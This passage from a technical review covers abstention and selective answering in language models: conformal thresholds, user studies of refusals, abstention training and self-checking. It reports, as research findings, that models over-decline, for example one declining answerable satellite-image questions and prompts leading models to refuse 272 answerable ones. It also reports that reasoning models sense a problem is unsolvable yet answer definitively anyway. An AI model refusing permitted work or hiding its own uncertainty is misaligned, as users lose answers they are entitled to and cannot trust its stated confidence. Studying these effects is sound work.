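For tool calls, the ACUTE detector has three times the calibration error of the recalibrated token probability but leads to clearly better decisions. For summaries, the two lead to almost equally good decisions. The recalibrated probabilities are mostly close to the model's average accuracy, which keeps the calibration error low but makes it hard to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones with a threshold.

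The useless detector described above gets an AUC-EURO of 0.75, so a score of 0.79 can be much less impressive than it looks. AUC-EURO also averages over penalties that a given operator would never use, so Subramani and colleagues report separate values for low, medium and high penalties. On MMLU, for λ of 2 or more, token probability scores 0.54, the recalibrated version 0.74 and ACUTE 0.80, a wider spread than in the overall average.

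### Setting the threshold from an error budget

Many operators can't put a number on λ but can say what share of errors they would accept. *Conformal risk control* turns such an error budget into a threshold. It works with any detector score, calibrated or not, though a poor score will force the system to withhold more. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. *Calibration set.* The operator collects *n* questions like those that users will ask, has the model answer them, grades the answers and records the detector's scores.
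2. *Error budget.* The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
3. *Threshold.* For each possible threshold, the operator counts the wrong answers that the system would have given. The operator then picks the most permissive threshold for which (wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most α.
4. *Guarantee.* On the next question, the chance that the system gives a wrong answer is at most α.

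With 999 calibration questions and a budget of 10%, the system may give up to 99 wrong answers. The method assumes the worst case, that the system also answers the new question wrongly, which makes 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. According to *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used a conformal method of this kind to limit a language model's hallucination rate, with agreement among repeated answers as the score.

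This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of *all questions*, which differs from selective risk. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong stays within a 10% limit, although half of its answers are wrong.

Selective risk is harder to guarantee because it can rise or fall as the threshold moves, as it did in the earlier list of ten answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, handle this with a safety margin. For each threshold, they count the errors among the answers given in the calibration set and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest error rate still plausible given that count. They then pick the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is within the budget. If the system gives 200 calibration answers, the bound stays within 10% at 95% confidence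 only if at most 12 are wrong. Even with no errors, the system must give at least 29 answers to support a 10% limit.

The resulting guarantee is that selective risk is at most 10%, with 95% probability. Salem and colleagues also call their procedure conformal risk control, but it is closer to the guaranteed-risk method of Geifman and El-Yaniv.

Even with a perfect detector, a system must withhold many answers to meet a tight selective-risk budget. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a proof by Kotte that, if the base rate of wrong answers *b* is above the budget α, the system must withhold at least (*b* − α) / (1 − α) of its answers. For a base rate of 40% and a budget of 10%, that is a third. Out of 100 answers, withholding 33 of the 40 wrong ones leaves 7 errors among 67 answers, or about 10%.

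The budget also doesn't show how many correct answers the system withholds. Salem and colleagues tested their thresholds on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, got 12.6% of all the questions wrong. With a 10% budget, it answered 85% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. Per 100 questions, the threshold withheld about 7 wrong answers and 8 correct ones, so it helps only if λ is above roughly 1.3. Gemma-3-4B, whose scores separated right from wrong answers less well, could answer only 29% of the questions under the same budget.

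A guarantee also can't turn a weak score into a strong one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) provides bounds on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. Its method had the best result of those it compared, but only 75.0% of the answers were correct on average over six datasets.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to appear in any order, like cards in a shuffled deck. The assumption fails if users start asking harder questions, or if the developer changes the model or the prompt. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified risk bounds without stating this assumption.

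Salem and colleagues show how easily a threshold can fail when the prompt changes. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The selective risk was 20.3%, twice the budget. Setting a new threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. Switching to a more formally worded prompt didn't cause this problem, and an operator couldn't have known in advance from the two prompts which one was safe.

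Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to an average. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a related method, which removes doubtful claims from longer texts, doesn't provide certainty for each answer and depends on the grader's judgement of what counts as correct. An average can also hide poor performance on a group of questions. If a model is very reliable on easy questions, a single threshold can let through too many errors on hard ones and still meet the overall error budget.

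To test this, Salem and colleagues sorted the ARC questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty. They set the threshold on an equal mix and then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Over 500 random splits of the data, they counted how often the error rate exceeded the 10% budget:

| Model | One threshold for all questions | One threshold per difficulty group |
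| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Sorting questions into groups by the same score that the threshold uses could exaggerate the effect. With groups defined by a different model's uncertainty, a single threshold still went over budget in 31% to 39% of the splits, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Some of these failures would have occurred even if the mix of questions had not changed. With the same mix, Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 11% of splits, although the method allows for only 5%. The small test set, about 590 questions, is a likelier cause than the small calibration set that Salem and colleagues blame, because a small calibration set should make the upper bound more cautious. The guarantee covers the long-run error rate, but the rate measured on a few hundred answers also varies by chance, so it can exceed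 the budget more than 5% of the time.

Separate thresholds need enough labelled questions in each group, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one guarantee fails. The full method of Salem and colleagues, HG-CRC, arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to, for example, hard questions in one subject, and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. For each question, it starts with the most specific group and moves to the next broader one if that group has too little data or its threshold would withhold the answer.

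HG-CRC never exceeded the 10% risk budget with Qwen3-4B in 500 splits of the unchanged mix, but it reduced coverage from 85% to 48%. Its selective risk was 1.8%, far below the budget. Per 100 questions, it withheld about 32 more correct answers than the single threshold did and 5 more wrong ones, so the extra protection is worthwhile only if λ is above about 6.

Some methods don't assume exchangeability. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) updates the abstention rule after each question, using partial feedback instead of a known correct answer. The updates are meant to bring the average excess over the risk target towards zero over time, which doesn't protect the first users after a sudden change. A simpler option is to tune the threshold on held-out questions and claim no formal guarantee, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction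 in LLMs* (2026) does.

### How people react to abstentions and warnings

The calculations so far assume that an abstention is worth exactly 0 and does not affect how people treat the next answer. Little research has examined either assumption, and the most direct evidence comes from two controlled experiments from 2026.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Zero, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group. Half of the rest were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

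Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. If we measured value by satisfaction, a false answer would be worth roughly two thirds of a correct one, λ would be negative, and no threshold would be worth setting. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on such ratings could teach them to guess. But the participants had nothing at stake, so their ratings reflect annoyance rather than the harm a false answer can do.

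When there were two refusals, giving a short reason, such as "I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Participants' overall rating of the system didn't differ significantly between the groups.

People also didn't rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as more accurate. Refusals replaced as many correct answers as false ones, so half the answers given were false in every group. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't take refusals as a sign of a more selective system, but the experiment can't show whether people would notice an improvement if a detector withheld mostly errors.

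Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied reliance instead of satisfaction. Their analysis included 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, first alone and then with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the system would give advice only when it was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The advice was always sound, so each abstention was in effect a false alarm, but participants got no feedback and couldn't know that.

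On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. The table shows how often people changed their choice to follow it:

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of participant was statistically significant, but the drop among people with lower self-rated skill was not significant on its own. Among self-rated experts whose first choice had been wrong, those who always received advice became less willing to follow it over time (from 57% to 41%), while those with abstentions did not (61% to 67%). Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstentions spared the experts the effort of weighing another recommendation. In their analysis, this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference, so most of it remains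 unexplained.

Both studies held answer quality constant, which isolates people's reaction to abstention but leaves out its main purpose, improving the quality of the answers given. Neither study measured what happens when users discover that a refusal was unnecessary.

A system can also show the flagged answer with a warning and let the reader decide. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that warnings help people notice more hallucinations. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to rely on them. Such a warning helps if the answer is wrong, but after a false alarm it discourages people from using a correct one.

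People may also stop paying attention to warnings. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on medical software in which clinicians who received large numbers of recommendations developed "alert fatigue" and accepted far fewer of them. If readers act on only half of the warnings, the detector's benefit is half as large. This is more likely when the model is accurate, because most warnings about its answers may then be false.

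If abstentions annoy users or waste their time, an operator can assign each one a penalty *a*. Withholding a wrong answer then gains λ − *a*, and withholding a correct one loses 1 + *a*. In the 100-answer example, a penalty of 0.2 raises the break-even λ from 0.21 to 0.46. For the model that is wrong 10% of the time, it rises from 1.3 to 1.7. Chow's rule becomes *p* > (λ − *a*) / (1 + λ), so with λ = 1 and *a* = 0.2, the system should answer whenever it is more than 40% likely to be right, instead of 50%.

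## How much does abstention improve short factual answers?

In the September 2025 SimpleQA experiment by Obeso and colleagues, the system replied "I don't know" as soon as a probe scored any token of the answer above 0.5. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

Multiplying the two figures gives shares of all questions. Correct answers fell from 21.2% to 9.6%, and wrong answers fell from 54.9% to 9.5%. Per 100 questions, the detector removed about 45.4 wrong answers and 11.6 correct ones, so the break-even λ is 11.6 / 45.4, or about 0.26. These results and the last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. The calculation here assumes that the detector only removed answers and didn't change any.

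| Model | Attempted | Accuracy when attempting | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | λ for which the detector is the best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2% → 9.6% | 54.9% → 9.5% | 0.26 to 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0% → 1.1% | 8.1% → 1.1% | 0.13 to 0.95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5% → 2.9% | 24.0% → 4.7% | 0.14 to 0.60 |
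| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4% → 2.1% | 54.4% → 7.1% | 0.07 to 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4% → 1.3% | 75.0% → 9.9% | 0.05 to 0.13 |

All five are open models from 2024 and early 2025. Below the range in the last column, the model scores better without the detector. Above it, refusing every question scores better than using the model with or without the detector. The low break-even values at the bottom don't mean that the detector worked better there. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 71% of its correct answers, compared with 55% for Llama-3.3-70B, but it had so few that losing them lowered its score only a little.

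Obeso and colleagues call the trade impractical for people who expect both accuracy and helpfulness. The system answers only 19 questions in 100 and gets half of those wrong, so few people would use it. The break-even λ of 0.26 only compares it with Llama-3.3-70B without a detector. It is an improvement on that model, since a wrong answer usually does more than a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

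The detector was also much weaker on SimpleQA than its TriviaQA results suggest. It stopped 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones, so an alarm multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by only 1.5, compared with seven in the 100-answer example. Part of the gap may arise because Obeso and colleagues scored only the words that named the answer on TriviaQA, whereas on SimpleQA a high score on any token was enough to stop the reply. The detector's training data also included TriviaQA questions, which may have contributed to the gap.

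### Filter the answers or train the model?

Obeso and colleagues used selective answering. Two methods show how the alternative, abstention training, works.

*R-Tuning*, from 2024, uses supervised examples. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the developer first grades the model's answers to a set of training questions. Each training example contains the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the evaluator treats "I am unsure" as an abstention.

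*TruthRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question and receives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Because the error penalty is 1, the ideal model would answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

In theory, a developer could make a model answer more or fewer questions by changing the reward for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 should lower the ideal confidence threshold for answering to 25%, and a reward of +0.5 should raise it to 75%. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, using three open models from 2024 and 2025 and three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions (NQ), PopQA and TriviaQA. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage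 points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, it varied by seven points, but the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, the opposite of the expected effect.

They also tried lower rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5-7B. At −1, where abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly to about where it stayed for all the higher rewards, although an ideal model would still have answered any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right.

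### Answering better or abstaining better

To find out what abstention training contributes, Zhang and colleagues compared it with selective answering at matched coverage. A trained model's lower risk can come from better answers or from better choices about which ones to withhold, and they separate the two with an exact equation:

selective risk = *b* / *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

*b* is the original model's base rate of wrong answers, and *c* is coverage. *A*, the answering ability, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *D*, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

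In the 100-answer example, *b* is 0.40, *c* is 0.66, *A* is 0 because the system doesn't change any answers, and *D* is 28 / 34. The equation gives 0.606 − 0 − 0.424 = 0.182, which matches the earlier selective risk of 18%. If training had also corrected five more answers than it made wrong, *A* would be 5 / 66 and the risk would fall to 11%.

One of the real experiments happens to be very close to this example. Qwen2.5-7B gets about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong if it answers all of them, and TruthRL training left it answering 72.7%. The number of answers per 100 questions follows from the published risks and the equation:

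| System | Withheld questions the original model got wrong (*D*) | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, answering everything | | 60 | 40 |
| Original model, filtered by token probability | 44% | 45 | 28 |
| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 87% | 57 | 16 |
| TruthRL | 86% | 61 | 12 |

Token probability was hardly better than withholding answers at random, which would give a *D* of 40%. Semantic entropy was slightly better than TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL still gave four more correct answers and four fewer wrong ones, because training had improved its answers. It even gave slightly more correct answers than the original model did when it answered every question.

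The averages over all nine combinations show the same pattern. *D* was 59% for token probability, 75% for P(True), 85% for semantic entropy and 84% for TruthRL. *A* was about 5 points for TruthRL and near zero for the filters. So most of the apparent improvement in deciding when to abstain came from extra practice at answering questions, which the filtered model hadn't had.

The equation counts an abstention as a good decision whenever the *original* model would have been wrong, even if the model has since learned the answer in training. *D* therefore doesn't measure how well a trained model's abstentions match the questions it would now get wrong.

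### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and then use a filter for abstention. Zhang and colleagues call this *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select* (TAPS). The first stage gives the model +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The second shows the reader only answers whose confidence score meets an adjustable threshold.

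They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the abstention reward during training. Each row below gives the selective risk averaged over the nine combinations, at the coverage of that row's trained model. Both filtered systems use a probe as the detector.

| Abstention training method | Trained model | Original model with a filter | TAPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
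| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward 0 for abstaining) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than that filter but slightly worse on average than TAPS.

The results are better evidence that TAPS can match TruthRL than that it beats it. Across the three abstention rewards, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, with a mean advantage of 1.5 points. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was ahead by 5 points; on the other two models it was behind by 0.3 points. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because TruthRL models trained with different rewards behave very similarly. TAPS does, however, keep coverage adjustable.

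Training a model to be more accurate can damage the confidence scores that the filter needs. For Llama-3.1-8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating correct from wrong answers. The probe's scores worsened less because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained model. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 tests, because the better answers outweighed the weaker scores.

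Adding a filter to a TruthRL model also works, but the filter can only withhold more answers, not recover those the model declined to give. With Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on NQ and PopQA, while TAPS did better near the trained model's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed about equally well.

### Training a model to follow a caution setting

Coverage can remain adjustable after abstention training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a single model to abstain more or less often depending on an instruction in the prompt. The instructions ranged from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing".

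They first explain why ordinary reinforcement learning so often goes wrong here. If a model abstains on nearly every attempt, it almost never produces a correct answer that training could reward, and the signal that would pull it away from abstaining shrinks towards zero. In a maze task where an agent could reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, two standard methods soon produced agents that always retreated. Their own method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

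(1 − *w*) × log P(correct) + *w* × log(1 − P(wrong))

where *w* sets the degree of caution. The logarithm of a very small probability is steep, so the training signal stays strong even when correct answers have become rare.

On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, GracefulRL's most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of attempts to 8.9% compared with ordinary training, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The break-even λ is about 0.04. GracefulRL also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than a model that had learned to state its confidence and abstained when that confidence was below a threshold.

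This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues. The rival filter used the model's own stated confidence, not a probe fitted after accuracy training, and the models were small versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The task may also matter. A model working on a mathematics problem can detect a contradiction or run out of approaches, and the trained models often wrote that they were stuck before abstaining. A question about an obscure date offers fewer such clues. Even in the most cautious setting, at least a third of the AIME answers the model gave were wrong, since it answered 8.9% of the problems incorrectly and at most 17.8% correctly.

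### Does a better filter work on other questions?

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each system on questions from the same source. Terven and colleagues tried a filter on questions from a second source without refitting the filter. They used Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%, as in their calibration test.

Their *learned selector* is a separately trained copy of the model, with a small set of extra weights. It reads a question and a proposed answer, but not the reference answer, and predicts whether the proposed answer is correct. To train it, they had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and graded all 8,000. They used another 500 questions to calibrate its predictions. They compared the selector with their calibrated P(True) filter and with four versions of reinforcement learning applied to the answering model itself.

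| Averages over both thresholds | TriviaQA: coverage / risk | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage / risk | NQ-Open: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20% / 23% | +0.024 | 11% / 64% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 31% / 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% / 43% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 28% / 22% | +0.009 | 10% / 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Refusing every question | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

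On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers and made fewer errors. The comparison at the 65% threshold is the most useful because the two filters had nearly the same coverage, 40% and 41%. The selector reduced the risk from 23% to 16%. Both filters judged the same answers, so the improvement comes entirely from better separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which P(True) was a weaker score than semantic entropy and left room for improvement.

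On NQ-Open, the selector scored better than the P(True) filter but worse than refusing every question. Only 54% of its answers were right at the 65% threshold, and 66% at the 85% threshold. Strict grading explains some of this shortfall. After Terven and colleagues corrected the labels they had reviewed by hand, the selector's average score rose to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than refusing every question.

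The reinforcement learning results are inconclusive. The differences between the four versions changed direction from one training run to the next, and every confidence interval included zero. This may be because training compared eight responses to the same question with one another, which can cause a problem similar to the one Arora and colleagues describe. If none of the eight is an abstention, a higher penalty lowers every reward equally and the comparison doesn't change, so the model learns nothing about when abstaining would have been better. The selector also took less time to train, with three runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve runs of reinforcement learning.

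### Can a model check its own answers?

Asking the model to verify its own answer, as P(True) does, requires one extra pass through the model but no training. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether that pass is worth the extra computation, using five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

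The comparison included two scores that need no extra pass. One is the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen option, and the other is their sum. In both cases, the evaluator converts the scores of all the options into probabilities that add up to 1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which self-verification worked best:

| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge: AUC | ARC-Challenge: coverage at 10% risk | TruthfulQA: AUC | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% risk |
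| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average token score | 0.56 | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.89 | 46% | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| Summed token score | 0.75 | 33% | 0.74 | 12% |

With self-verification, an operator who accepts a 10% error rate could have the model answer almost half of the science questions but almost none of the TruthfulQA ones. Phalod took these figures from the test results themselves, so they are probably a little optimistic. The other models did worse on TruthfulQA. For TinyLlama-1.1B, self-verification had an AUC of 0.36, which means the model usually expressed more confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the verification prompt lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.55.

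Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the paper stresses that the experiment doesn't establish this. The suggestion is plausible because a model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when asked to check.

The summed token score often did as well as self-verification or better, with no extra computation. With Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, self-verification had the higher AUC (0.76 against 0.69), but the summed score had the better AURC (0.23 against 0.28). The two scores were sometimes applied to different answers, because self-verification checked the option with the best average token score, while the other method used the option with the best summed score. The distinction Zhang and colleagues draw applies here too, since a system can have a better risk-coverage curve because it gives better answers, even if its confidence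 score is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence can also come from outside the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests a system that breaks a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate language model then estimates whether sentences from the literature support or contradict each condition. In tests with six models on two sets of biomedical and other scientific questions, accuracy differed only modestly between the models, while withholding the least certain results substantially reduced the risk at moderate coverage. However, the confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any single essential condition, so one well-documented condition can produce a high score even when the system has found no evidence about the others.

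### Questions that have no answer

All these experiments used questions with a known answer, so abstaining was only a way to avoid a mistake. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't state.

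AbstentionBench combines 20 question sets and includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack essential information or have an unclear purpose. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues created more by deleting everything before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model also counts as abstaining if it points out the missing information or gives an answer with suitable caveats.

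The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, had almost the same average recall.

Training models to reason step by step worsened abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts but their final answer was definite. Giving them more reasoning tokens made their answers to ordinary problems more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved, but don't include this in their answers. If that holds more widely, a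 probe on the activations might catch some of these cases.

Small differences on the benchmark may reflect judging errors, because a language model classifies answers as abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, while *TIAR* (2026), a paper on abstention training that uses the same benchmark and judge, reports 82.3%.

A carefully written system prompt increased abstention in AbstentionBench. But more abstention helps only if models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong, and *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) suggests that they may not. It added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which then declined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had matched the reference almost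 as well as their answers to the questions they still attempted (average F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match). The gap wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for differences between models, so it isn't clear that the models were declining the questions they were more likely to get wrong.

Models that can search for information also often fail to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that retrieve documents before answering. Ten models correctly abstained on 50.9% of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed a short scenario that introduced each question, the figure rose to 57.4%, while the models attempted almost as many of the answerable questions as before. Tests with bare questions may therefore overstate how often models correctly abstain when people write longer messages, as they often do. Better retrieval can also reduce correct abstention.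 With a simple keyword search, Command A, one of the models, correctly abstained on 77% of the unanswerable questions and reached an accuracy of 65%. With a more elaborate search that reordered the results by relevance, its accuracy rose to 71% but correct abstention fell to 67%.

The newest models can be much better at recognizing when evidence is missing, at least in one specialized test. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests them with questions about changes in satellite images and lets them reply "insufficient evidence" to any question. That was the correct reply to 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models gave it in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5.

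Some of them also gave that reply when the evidence was sufficient. The table shows 41 questions that required the model to recognize something in the images and draw a map. The last two columns are arithmetic.

| Model | Declined | Right when answering | Correct per 100 attempts | Wrong per 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50 | 4 |
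| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72 | 20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69 | 22 |

Astra was almost always right when it answered, but gave far fewer correct answers than GPT-6 Sol. Astra is the better choice only if λ is above about 1.6. The table doesn't compare the models at matched coverage, so it can't show which is better at judging when to abstain.

Another model could answer many of the questions they declined. Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, including questions that didn't need a map, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models typically made only two or three tool calls before abstaining on a recognition question, usually without looking at an image, but made five to ten before giving an answer.

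## Does checking flagged answers work better than withholding them?

Withholding a wrong answer spares the reader an error but doesn't supply the right answer. Verification sometimes does, because a search, a stronger model or another attempt can find what the first attempt missed. But checking takes time and computation, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Checking works better than withholding if enough of the flagged answers are right after the check, and the proportion needed depends on the error penalty λ.

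### Repairs and breakages

A check can have four results:

| | Correct after the check | Wrong after the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct draft | Confirmed | Broken |
| Wrong draft | Repaired | Left wrong |

The *repair rate* is the share of wrong drafts that become correct. The *breakage rate* is the share of correct drafts that become wrong.

The check in the 100-answer example repaired 14 of the 28 flagged wrong drafts and confirmed all 6 flagged correct ones. If it had instead made 1 of those 6 wrong, the reader would have received 54 + 14 + 5 = 73 correct answers and 12 + 14 + 1 = 27 wrong ones.

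This is better than no intervention for any λ, because both systems answer every question and the check repairs more answers than it breaks.

Withholding the flagged answers would leave 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. Checking them gives 19 more correct answers but 15 more wrong ones, so withholding is better once λ exceeds 19 / 15, or about 1.27. Chow's rule leads to the same result. At a λ of 1.27, the system should give only answers that are more than 56% likely to be right, and 19 of the 34 flagged answers, or 56%, are correct after the check.

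### Checking first, then withholding

A system can also combine checking and withholding by withholding an answer when a search finds nothing relevant or the sources disagree. Suppose it withholds 12 of the 34 checked answers for these reasons, and 10 of the 12 are wrong and 2 are correct.

| Intervention | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
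| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −100 |
| Withhold flagged answers | 54 | 12 | 34 | 42 | 6 |
| Check flagged answers | 73 | 27 | 0 | 46 | −35 |
| Check, then withhold unresolved ones | 71 | 17 | 12 | 54 | 3 |

With these invented numbers, the combination is the best of the four for any λ between 0.2 and 3.4. Its success depends on the system recognizing when a check has failed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard uncertainty scores can fail to rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer, so running the original detector again may not be enough.

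Another option is a verifier that compares the answer with the evidence and can decline to give a verdict. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) tested one on summaries, and 71% of its warnings were right. When it skipped the roughly 10% of cases where its confidence was lowest, the share of correct warnings rose to 80%. The test used ready-made examples with clean, relevant sources, so it doesn't show how many answers a reader would gain or lose.

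### Can a model correct itself?

The simplest check is to ask the model to reconsider its answer without giving it new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that this can make a model's reasoning less accurate.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) ran a broader test with 29 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about whether a correlation implies a cause (Corr2Cause). They then revised every answer, which lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

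With *b* as the base rate of wrong answers, the effect of revising everything is

change in accuracy = *b* × repair rate − (1 − *b*) × breakage rate

| Model and task | Base rate | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
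| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 11% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

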